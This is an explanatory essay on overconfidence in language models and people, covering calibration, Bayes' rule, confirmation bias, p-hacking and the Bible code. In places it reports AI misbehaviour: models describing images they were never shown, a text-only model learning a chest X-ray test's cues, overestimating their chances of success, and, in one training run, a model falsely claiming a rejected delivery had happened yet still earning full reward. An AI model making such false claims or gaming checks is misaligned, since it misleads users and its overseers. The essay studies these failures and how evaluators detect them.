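# Overconfident reasoning in AI systems and how evaluators detect it

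## What would it mean for an AI system to have an unjustified sense of expertise?

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy or evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it in people for half a century, and AI researchers now study it in language models. A language model can sound like a specialist when it gives a diagnosis or a legal opinion, and it often sounds the same when it has little evidence for its answer. People act on such answers, frequently without any way to check them.

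In one example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, researchers asked InternVL3-38B a medical question and attached a blank image. The model answered, "The large hypodense mass is emanating from the pituitary gland." (Hypodense tissue looks darker than its surroundings on a scan.) It gave the same answer word for word when the researchers replaced the blank image with an unrelated picture.

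Whether that sentence is true, whether the model had grounds for it and whether it would convince a reader are separate questions. If the scan that belonged with the question did show a pituitary mass, the answer would be true of the patient, but only by luck, because nothing in the blank image supported it. It would also convince many readers, since it is specific, technical and free of hedges. If a clinician's upload silently failed, they would see the same kind of sentence as if it had worked.

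AI models often confidently describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) assembled questions about images in 20 categories, removed the images, and counted how often a model described visual details without any sign of doubt. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other leading models of late 2025 did so more than 60% of the time on average.

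The group also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray test, with every X-ray removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. It had learned the hidden textual cues and structural patterns of the test. Its answers therefore had good support as predictions of the answer key but very little as statements about a patient's lungs, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between these two kinds of support.

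### How much confidence the evidence allows

Justification comes in degrees. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on the degree, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds that a theory is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false.

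*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. If a sketch is twice as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer (a likelihood ratio of 2), the odds of "engineer" should go from 30:70 to 60:70 in the first group, a probability of 46%, and from 70:30 to 140:30 in the second, a probability of 82%. Both groups gave essentially the same answers, because they judged how well the sketch matched the profession and ignored the prior odds.

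The blank image is a limiting case because it is equally probable whether or not the patient has a pituitary mass. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it should not change the odds of a mass. Any justified confidence in the model's answer must come from the wording of the question and how common such masses are.

For most real questions, nobody can specify the prior odds or the likelihood ratio precisely, so it is hard to judge a single answer this way. Evaluators therefore tend to look at many answers at once.

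### Ways of being overconfident

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defines a calibrated model as one for which 80% of the statements it rates at 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common score for discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

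A model can have good calibration or good discrimination without having both. A model that gets 60% of questions right and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A model that states 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one is badly overconfident, but a user who knew this pattern could use it to separate the right answers from the wrong ones without error.

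The same score can be applied to readers' confidence, and it shows how much an answer's persuasiveness can differ from its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), GPT-3.5's own confidence in its answers scored 0.75. The confidence of people who read those answers with the model's default explanations scored 0.59, which is not much better than chance.

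Calibration and discrimination describe a set of numbers. They leave open what a person or a model is overconfident about, and Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, complained that psychologists had been using one word for three different errors:

- **Overestimation** is too high a view of one's own performance. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
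- **Overplacement** is too high a view of one's standing among others. She believes she came top when half the class beat her.
- **Overprecision** is too much certainty that a belief is accurate. People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile choose ranges so narrow that the truth falls inside less than half the time.

A person can overestimate her own score and still underestimate how she compares with others. Suppose students expect scores of five out of ten on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone gets two. One student has a rough feeling that it went badly, partly discounts that feeling because such feelings are unreliable, and guesses that she got three. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, say four. She has overestimated her own score and wrongly ranked herself below her classmates. On a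 very easy quiz, she would make the opposite errors, underestimating her score and ranking herself above her classmates. She doesn't have to be vain to make these errors, because they result from applying Bayes' rule to poor information.

*Blind Spots* (2026) reports a test in which models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of success before starting, and every model overestimated. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew by two or three points. The averages cannot distinguish between two possible explanations, that the models relied on a prior expectation of success or that they took little account of the task.

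When confidence is measured question by question, overestimation and overprecision cannot be distinguished. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur both overrates their answer and holds a belief too firmly. About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted measured confidence this way, and most tests of language models do too.

Overplacement is even harder to apply to AI systems. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes an attempt to measure it by having a model answer once as itself and again in the role of a layman, an expert or a randomly chosen person. The "others" in that comparison are the same model under a different description, which is quite different from comparing a student with classmates. Moore has since given people and language models the same task, guessing how others answered survey questions, to measure all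 three errors in both. The Social Science Prediction Platform invited forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026 on its page *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*.

### A "sense of expertise" without feelings

A language model's "sense of expertise" can refer to three things that researchers can observe. The first is the model's statements about its competence, such as "I am 90% sure". The second is its behavior, including whether it answers, abstains or checks. The third is what its internal signals track, above all the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. Evaluators cannot settle whether a model also has a feeling of expertise, as a surgeon presumably does, but for most purposes they can study these three things without knowing.

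Keeling and Street use the question of who directed *Fight Club* to illustrate three ways of measuring a model's confidence. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed the film, and it might answer "75%". She can ask 100 times who directed the film and count how often the model answers Fincher. Or she can ask whether the claim is true or false and read off the probability the model assigns to the word "True". In practice, the three numbers often differ.

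In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show the answer to a user or withdraw it. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In four models without extended reasoning, verbal ratings on a labelled scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities for the answer options scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as expressing a willingness to commit to an answer more than an estimate that the answer is correct.

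Part of the reason may be that a model produces a statement of confidence the same way it produces any other text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses results suggesting that stated confidence imitates how people talk in the training data. Further training seems to make the problem worse. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained only to predict text show a weak link between stated and internal confidence, and models further trained to follow instructions show almost none, because nearly all their ratings bunch near the top of the scale. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds the worst mismatches in cases where a model states high confidence even though its accuracy is low and its internal probabilities are spread over several answers.

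Action can part company with both. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering then pays only when confidence is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty in advance and found that they almost never abstained, however high it went. On HLE, a very hard expert-level exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 and above, its choices matched what its own stated confidence recommended only 26% of the time. When the researchers applied the formula to those stated numbers on the model's behalf, it lost far fewer points. The stated confidence contained useful information that the model's choices did not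 reflect.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline fitted their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. This conflicts less than it seems to with what Wang and colleagues found. With equal stakes the break-even point is a 50% chance of success, which an overconfident model's estimates exceed on most tasks, and Wang and colleagues also saw mostly consistent choices when penalties were low. In addition, Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's appetite for risk from its choices, which makes it easier for those choices to count as rational.

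Researchers disagree about how far any of this justifies saying that a model *believes* something about itself. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute degrees of confidence to models mean it literally. They also argue that models may well have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that current measurements could miss them if they exist. Other researchers stress that people are prone to see understanding where there is none, as they did even with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. Some conclude that good performance on a test is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as the right kind of internal representation. Rushing (2024) argues against this rule in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*.

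Rushing restated the rule in terms of probability and derived an absurdity. Under the rule, success on the test alone does not change the probability that a system has the ability. Its defenders also hold that success raises that probability for systems with the theoretical feature, F, that failure lowers it for systems without F, and that F makes the ability more likely. Success therefore counts in favour of the ability in both groups but makes no difference overall, which can happen only if F is more common among the systems that fail. A trash can that does not answer questions would then be more likely to have F than an undergraduate who does.

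The argument refutes the claim that behaviour is no evidence at all, and Rushing contends that a softer version, that it is very weak evidence, runs into similar trouble. Bad experiments are still a problem, however. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on anecdote and read human traits into the animals. Both points fit the odds form of Bayes' rule, by which behaviour is evidence of an ability to the extent that it would be less probable without the ability. Fluent expert prose is weak evidence by that standard, since training on expert prose can produce it with or without the expertise. Removing the X-ray and checking whether the answer changes is a much better test.

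### When expert intuition deserves trust

People, too, often cannot explain how they reached a judgment, and some of those judgments are excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to identify which ones. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

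Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict it. Poker meets it despite the uncertainty of each hand, because good bets make money over time. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. An early twentieth-century physician often had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. This spread the disease, so the intuitions seemed correct.

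The conditions do not include how sure the expert feels. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) used the term "illusion of validity" for great confidence in highly fallible judgments. They asked subjects to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that all the tests predicted equally well. The tests in one pair correlated strongly with each other; the tests in the other pair did not. Two uncorrelated tests provide more information because the second does not repeat the first. Yet subjects were more confident with the correlated pair, because the scores agreed and formed a coherent picture, even though their predictions from it were less accurate. Knowing about the illusion does not dispel it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman still felt sure he could predict how officer candidates would perform, even after statistics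 had shown that his assessments were nearly worthless.

The same two conditions apply to language models, and whether they are met depends on the domain. Chess meets both. *Bongard* (2026) cites networks that learned from chess positions to play at grandmaster level without searching ahead, a nearly pure case of trained intuition. Mathematics and programming come close, since a proof checker or a test suite can provide prompt feedback. Share prices and long-range political forecasts fail the first condition because they lack the regularities a model would need to learn, however much it is trained.

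Contracts are an intermediate case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models predicted the meaning of a highly familiar type of agreement as accurately without seeing any of its language as with it. When the researchers reversed the meaning of contracts, the models kept their original predictions. Standard deals follow regular patterns, but those patterns mislead when the parties have negotiated different terms.

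The review of occupations that Kahneman and Klein relied on put intelligence analysts and court judges among the experienced professionals who perform poorly. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) therefore seems too generous when it cites Kahneman and Klein and suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet their conditions for skilled intuition. A model that learns from these experts' judgments would have the same gaps in skill.

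The feedback condition is the bigger problem for language models. When a model learns to predict text, it gets immediate, clear feedback, but only on which word came next, so it is rewarded for predicting a confident misdiagnosis as much as a sound diagnosis. Later training can reward correct results where someone can check them. In other cases, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) observes, feedback mostly takes the form of comments, which trainers then reduce to a single number. Automatic checks can also reward a model that makes false claims. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a training task in which a delivery had been rejected. The model acknowledged the error in one run and claimed in the other that the delivery had already happened. Both runs later completed an approved delivery and earned full reward, because the checker looked only at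 the final state.

The text-only model that beat the radiologists resulted from the same problem. It had a regular environment and excellent feedback, and it became expert at the test. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some of a professional's tasks but not others "fractionated expertise". They consider it a source of overconfidence because neither the professional nor an onlooker can easily tell which tasks the skill covers.

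They also observed that people whose work brings clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their competence. Language models have so far not shown the same restraint in programming, the domain where it would be most expected. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Most models did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but all of them overestimated their overall success. In the contract experiment, the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half, yet every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after the model had received feedback on repeated failures.

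## How can ambiguous evidence come to look like strong support for a favoured theory?

A manager thinks it as likely as not that one of her staff is about to resign. Over a month she notices ten small things about him: an updated online profile, a long lunch, a quiet meeting and so on. People who are about to leave do each of these slightly more often than people who are staying. Suppose that each clue has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and that the clues are independent, so that each adds something the others don't. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

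$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

Even odds become 2.6 to 1, a probability of about 72%. That might justify a conversation with him, but hardly a job advertisement.

Now suppose she treats each clue as twice as probable if he is leaving. None of these readings looks extreme by itself, but together the ten clues multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and her confidence rises to 99.9%. She has overstated the strength of each clue by a factor of less than two, but their combined strength by a factor of almost 400.

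She can also go wrong by counting one clue many times. Suppose the ten clues are reports from ten colleagues that he is leaving, and all ten heard it from the same unreliable gossip. She then has only one clue, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which supports a probability of about 52%.

If her errors were random, she would overrate some clues and underrate others, and the errors would partly cancel. But a theory she already leans towards can push her errors in the same direction, so they add up.

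### Counting an interpretation as new evidence

In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) built a simple mathematical model of how this happens. A person starts with even odds on two theories. He then receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true theory with probability $\theta$, a number between 0.5 and 1. The likelihood ratio of one signal is $\theta/(1-\theta)$. Whenever he leans towards one theory, he reads supporting signals correctly but misreads a contrary signal as a supporting one with probability $q$. He doesn't know that he does this, and he otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

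Suppose a person with confirmation bias perceives three signals for A and then two for B. He thinks the evidence favours A by one signal. An observer who knew about his bias would be less sure, because the person was already leaning towards A when the second and third signals arrived and may have misread them. If he had perceived the two signals for B first, the observer would be more confident in A than he is, because he came to favour A despite his bias towards B. People who have recently changed their minds are therefore underconfident in this model. But on average, a person has held his current belief for most of the time he has been collecting evidence, and Rabin and Schrag prove that people are overconfident on average.

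With a strong bias and mixed evidence, he can even favour the less probable theory. Suppose $\theta = 0.75$ and $q = 0.95$, and he has perceived four signals for A and three for B. He puts the odds at 3 to 1 for A, but the correct odds are 0.63 to 1, so B is more probable. Any signal he perceived as contrary to his belief must really have been contrary, whereas most of the supporting ones are weak evidence. With these numbers, he favours the less probable theory only a little over half a percent of the time, because such a strong bias rarely lets him perceive a mixed set of signals. With weaker signals and a milder bias, $\theta = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, he has a 27% chance of favouring the less probable theory after 50 signals.

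More evidence may not rescue him. Once he leans towards the wrong theory, he perceives support for it with probability $(1-\theta) + q\theta$. If that is more than one half, his belief tends to strengthen as he learns more, and he may never abandon it. This happens when

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

For $\theta = 0.75$, the threshold is one third. At $q = 0.5$, the reasoner has a 13% chance of ending up almost certain of the wrong theory, even after unlimited evidence.

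Weak evidence makes this much worse. The manager's clues, with their likelihood ratio of 1.1, correspond to a $\theta$ of about 0.524. The threshold is then 1 in 22, so misreading 5% of contrary clues can cause permanent error. If she misread a quarter of them, she would have a 42% chance of ending up certain and wrong, according to the formula. Rabin and Schrag warn against making too much of very weak signals, since people may ignore them. Their model also holds the strength of the bias constant, although a real person's bias probably grows with conviction.

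A story from the philosopher Karl Popper illustrates the process. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand similar cases. Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted each of those cases in the light of the ones before it, then counted each as further confirmation.

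An experiment by Darley and Gross (1983), which Rabin and Schrag describe, comes close to testing this directly. Seventy undergraduates watched a video of a nine-year-old girl at play. To one group she seemed to come from a prosperous suburb, and to the other from a poor part of the inner city. Half of each group then estimated her reading level. The other half first watched a second video, the same for both groups, in which she answered questions with mixed success.

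| Average estimate of reading level, in school grades | Inner-city background | Suburban background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background video only | 3.90 | 4.29 | 0.39 |
| Background plus question video | 3.71 | 4.67 | 0.96 |

The same footage lowered one estimate and raised the other. The experimenters supplied the first impressions, so differences in temperament can't easily explain why people judged the girl differently. Rabin and Schrag chose the reading figures because reading gave their view the least support of the three school subjects in the experiment.

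### Tests that a wrong theory would also pass

A person can read every piece of evidence correctly and still become overconfident if she collects only evidence that she would also have found if she were wrong. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Peter Wason (1960) told 29 undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

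The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. The students who were wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing, compared with eight for those who were right.

In Wason's experiment, one 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. Wason told her each time that the set fit the rule, and she announced that the rule was to add two. But all four sets fit both "add two" and "any increasing numbers", so each yes had a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two rules. A set such as 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished them, because it fits only the second.

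When Wason told the participant she was wrong, she proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the differences between neighbouring numbers were equal, and then that the same number was always added. These are nearly the same rule in different words. Wason compared such behaviour to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on bad pronunciation rather than doubting the magic. She finally tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer.

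The students who succeeded at once often tried sets that contradicted the reasons they had given for earlier ones. Their ratio of contradicting to conforming sets averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 among those who began with a wrong rule.

Wason made looking for confirmation almost certain to fail by choosing a rule broader than any his example was likely to suggest. Outside the laboratory, the truth is often narrower than the first guess, and then the same habit works well. Someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "add two" will try 1, 5, 9 and learn that the guess is wrong. Rabin and Schrag mention later work by Klayman and Ha arguing that trying cases one expects to fit can be a rational way to test a theory. The students' error was to become highly confident after answers that could hardly have been different. Researchers have since given the task to language models.

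Clinical psychologists have made a related mistake when assessing patients. In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws people and the psychologist infers traits from the drawings. Chapman and Chapman (1967) asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which traits, as Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) describe in *Illusory Correlation*. Ninety-one percent said unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasized head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such relationships.

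The Chapmans then gave students drawings, each labelled with symptoms of the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had assigned the labels at random, so there was no relationship between features of the drawings, such as the eyes, and symptoms, such as suspiciousness. The students still reported the same relationships as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the finding with the Rorschach inkblot test. The students had no professional experience to mislead them, so both groups most likely relied on ordinary verbal associations, such as the one between wary people and staring eyes.

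Training may even strengthen the illusion. Dowling and Graham (1976) paired the scales of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire, with ten descriptions of behaviour, again with no real relationship between them. Undergraduates saw a relationship for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI saw one for nine.

Watts and colleagues explain part of this by the cases people remember. Imagine a clinic with these records:

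| | Drew unusual eyes | Drew ordinary eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious patients | 30 | 70 |
| Other patients | 60 | 140 |

Unusual eyes were drawn by 30% of the suspicious patients and 30% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A psychologist there could still feel she had a lot of support for the theory, because she could accurately recall thirty suspicious patients who drew such eyes. She needs all four numbers to work out the ratio, but people mostly attend to the top left one, since a striking case that fits a theory is easier to remember than a patient who wasn't suspicious and drew ordinary eyes.

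### Bias with and without a motive

Wason's students had no reason to want the rule to be "add two". Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose the death penalty for their experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* because people do care about it. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters of capital punishment, who believed that it deterred murder, and 24 firm opponents, who doubted it. Both groups read about two invented studies. The death penalty appeared to deter murder in one study but not in the other. Each study came with a description of its methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies.

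On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the methods of the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than those of the study that found none. Opponents rated the methods of the study that found no deterrence 1.8 points higher. After reading everything, supporters reported that their attitudes had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against.

The students seem to have used the details of the studies to interpret the evidence in favour of their own views. When they had read only a study's result, both sides reported moving towards that result. Once they had also read the methods and criticisms, supporters of the death penalty reported that even the study with evidence against deterrence had left them slightly more in favour of it. Lord and colleagues proposed that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinize those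 they don't. Edwards and Smith (1996) later examined this proposal and found that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and thought of more objections to them.

The uneven ratings are a solid finding, but the hardening of attitudes is much less certain. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar results for both ratings and attitudes. They still reject the conclusion that mixed evidence drives people apart. The original experiment had no control group, since everyone read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

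They also point out that earlier replications that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much their attitudes had changed, found no polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. So people can judge an unwelcome study harshly and still learn something from it.

The uneven ratings don't prove that people's wishes influenced their judgment. The supporters favoured the death penalty, but they also already believed that it deterred murder, and a study with a surprising result deserves closer scrutiny whether or not the result is welcome. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs. Kunda distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular answer. Both goals influence which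 memories people search, which rules of inference they apply and how they judge what they find. People with a preferred answer tend to use the memories, rules and judgments most likely to yield it. But they can't simply believe what they like, because they have to be able to construct a justification that seems reasonable. Ambiguous evidence allows more such justifications, which makes it easier for people to reach the answer they prefer.

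An experiment Kunda published in 1987 shows how to check whether a motive is affecting people's judgment. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no difference among the men, who had no reason to feel threatened by the article. If heavy drinkers had doubted the article because of what they knew about caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern.

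Habits such as testing cases that fit a theory, or remembering the ones that did, can bias someone who has no preferred answer. A reward for accuracy should help someone who is favouring a welcome answer, since it gives her a competing goal, but it does little for someone who is already trying to be accurate and doesn't know that her method is poor. Rabin and Schrag cite an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) in which people were just as overconfident when money was at stake, which suggests that much overconfidence doesn't come from wanting a particular answer.

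### Fitting a theory to accidents

Scientists use statistical tests partly to protect themselves from these habits. By convention, they call a result significant at the 5% level if data at least that striking would appear no more than 5% of the time without any real effect. That protection assumes one test. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests on data with no real effects has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

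chance of at least one false positive.

Running many tests and reporting only the one that succeeds weakens the evidence, and likelihood ratios show by how much. Suppose a single planned test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the effect is real, which raises a 50% prior probability to 94%. If the researcher instead runs twenty independent tests and reports whichever one succeeds, she has a 64% chance of finding something to report when there is no effect. Her chance when the effect is real can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.6, and the same 50% prior rises to at most 61%. A reader who sees only the successful test will mistake it for a single planned test and overestimate the support it provides.

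This is a form of overfitting, in which someone fits a theory so closely to the existing data that it captures chance patterns and fails on new data. A researcher can do this without running twenty separate tests. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect, in which the researcher had four ordinary freedoms: to choose between two outcome measures, add more subjects if the first result fell short, account for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

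Simmons and his co-authors then used such freedoms on real data to support an impossible conclusion. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, they reported that the Beatles song had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant result. They had collected many other measurements they could have adjusted for, and they hadn't fixed the number of subjects in advance.

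Gelman and Loken, in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), argue that the problem arises even when an honest researcher performs only one analysis. They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at a mathematics problem when it is about health care or when it is about the military. Suppose the predicted difference appears only in men. The researcher can test just the men and explain that men are more ideological. If the difference had appeared only in women, she could have tested them instead, on the grounds that women are more sensitive to context. She never tries both tests and discards one, so she doesn't feel she is fishing for a result. But her chance of a false positive depends on all the analyses she would have chosen if the data had been different, and she usually can't count them.

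### The Bible code

In 1994 Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg reported in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis contained information about people born long after it was written. They looked for words spelled out by letters at equal intervals. In the English word "generalization", for example, every third letter starting from the first *n* spells "nazi". Any long text contains huge numbers of such words by chance, so finding one is not evidence of hidden information. The researchers therefore made a more careful claim, that the names of famous rabbis lay unusually close to the dates of their own births or deaths.

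To test it, they shuffled the dates among the rabbis many times and measured the distances again. The true pairing did better than almost all the shuffled ones. The Skeptic's *Are there hidden messages in the Bible?* gives the significance level as 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, and reports that the journal's editors found no serious errors in the argument. The same test on a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* showed nothing unusual. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, the editors published the paper as a "challenging puzzle" and did not mean to endorse it, but a bestselling book and several films followed.

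The shuffling was a sound way to rule out luck, provided that nobody had adjusted the list of names to fit the text. But a medieval rabbi may have a personal name, a family name, an acronym and the title of his best-known book, most of them with several spellings, and someone had to decide which to include. Sixteen yes-or-no decisions allow 65,536 versions of a list. If those versions were independent attempts, the best one would typically reach a significance level of about 0.00002 by luck. The versions overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide, but there were far more than sixteen decisions to make.

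McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, argued that the result merely reflected choices of this kind. Their most striking evidence was a new control. The original researchers had tested a translation of *War and Peace* with a list of rabbis' names that suited Genesis. *The Torah Codes*, by Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, explains that the critics used the same sort of freedom to draw up a different list, and found the same "code" in *War and Peace*. If the procedure can produce an impressive result from a text with no code in it, an impressive result from Genesis is weak evidence that Genesis has one.

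Witztum and his colleagues objected that the critics had deliberately chosen their list to get the result, while an outside scholar had helped to prepare the original. The objection is fair up to a point, because the *War and Peace* list proves that there was enough freedom in compiling a list to create the result, but not that anyone used that freedom in the original.

The critics also argued that if the original choices had been neutral, small changes to the data or the method should have strengthened the result about as often as they weakened it. Most of the changes weakened it. Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg found the same pattern in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations* when they varied a related list of nations. Almost every variation did worse than the original, as one would expect if someone had tuned the original to the text, knowingly or not. McKay and colleagues also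 ran many new experiments, none of which detected the code.

The control keeps all of a method's flexibility but removes whatever the method is supposed to detect. Asking for a diagnosis without providing the X-ray follows the same logic, as does asking an AI system to analyse data that contains no real effect.

### When prior belief should guide the reading

People should take their existing beliefs into account when they interpret evidence. If a pupil's experiment seems to show energy disappearing from a sealed flask, her teacher is right to blame the thermometer, because he has far better evidence for the conservation of energy than for the accuracy of school thermometers.

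The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), extends this defence to the uneven scrutiny that Lord and colleagues observed. Scientists spend more time on anomalies than on results they expected, and nobody faults them for it. Someone who examines an unwelcome study closely may find a real flaw in it or another explanation for its result. How strongly a study supports a theory depends partly on what else could explain the data, so she should take what she finds into account, and she may then reasonably be more confident in her original view than someone who read the same study quickly.

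In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp show mathematically that two people who both follow Bayes' rule can change their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence if they disagree about something else that affects how the evidence came about. Suppose two intelligence analysts both think it 50% likely that a factory makes weapons, and an informer says that it does. One analyst believes the informer tells the truth 80% of the time, and the other believes he is a double agent who lies 80% of the time. The first should now be 80% confident that the factory makes weapons, and the second 20%.

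The defence no longer applies when someone uses her interpretation as a further reason for the belief that produced it. Suppose a doctor thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a patient has pneumonia, and sees a shadow on the X-ray that would be equally probable with or without it. She can reasonably say that the shadow is probably pneumonia, because pneumonia was already probable, but her odds should stay at 3 to 1. If she records that the X-ray suggests pneumonia, and later multiplies her odds by 3 because of that record, she reaches 9 to 1, or 90%, even though the X-ray gave her no evidence either way. Rabin and Schrag make the same point about a teacher who marks an unclear answer generously because the pupil is good. The mark may be fair, but the teacher can't then cite it as proof that the pupil is good. Lord and colleagues themselves thought it proper to judge a study partly by one's existing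 beliefs, but wrong to treat that judgment as additional support for those beliefs.

Bayes' rule supplies a check that a person can apply before she looks at the evidence. Her present confidence must equal the average of the confidence she might have afterwards, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Here $H$ is the theory and $E$ is a possible result. If one result would make a reasoner more confident in the theory, another must make her less confident. The two analysts pass this test, since each would have changed confidence in the opposite direction had the informer denied that the factory made weapons. Adler would fail it if, as Popper suspected, he could have fitted any child's case to his theory.

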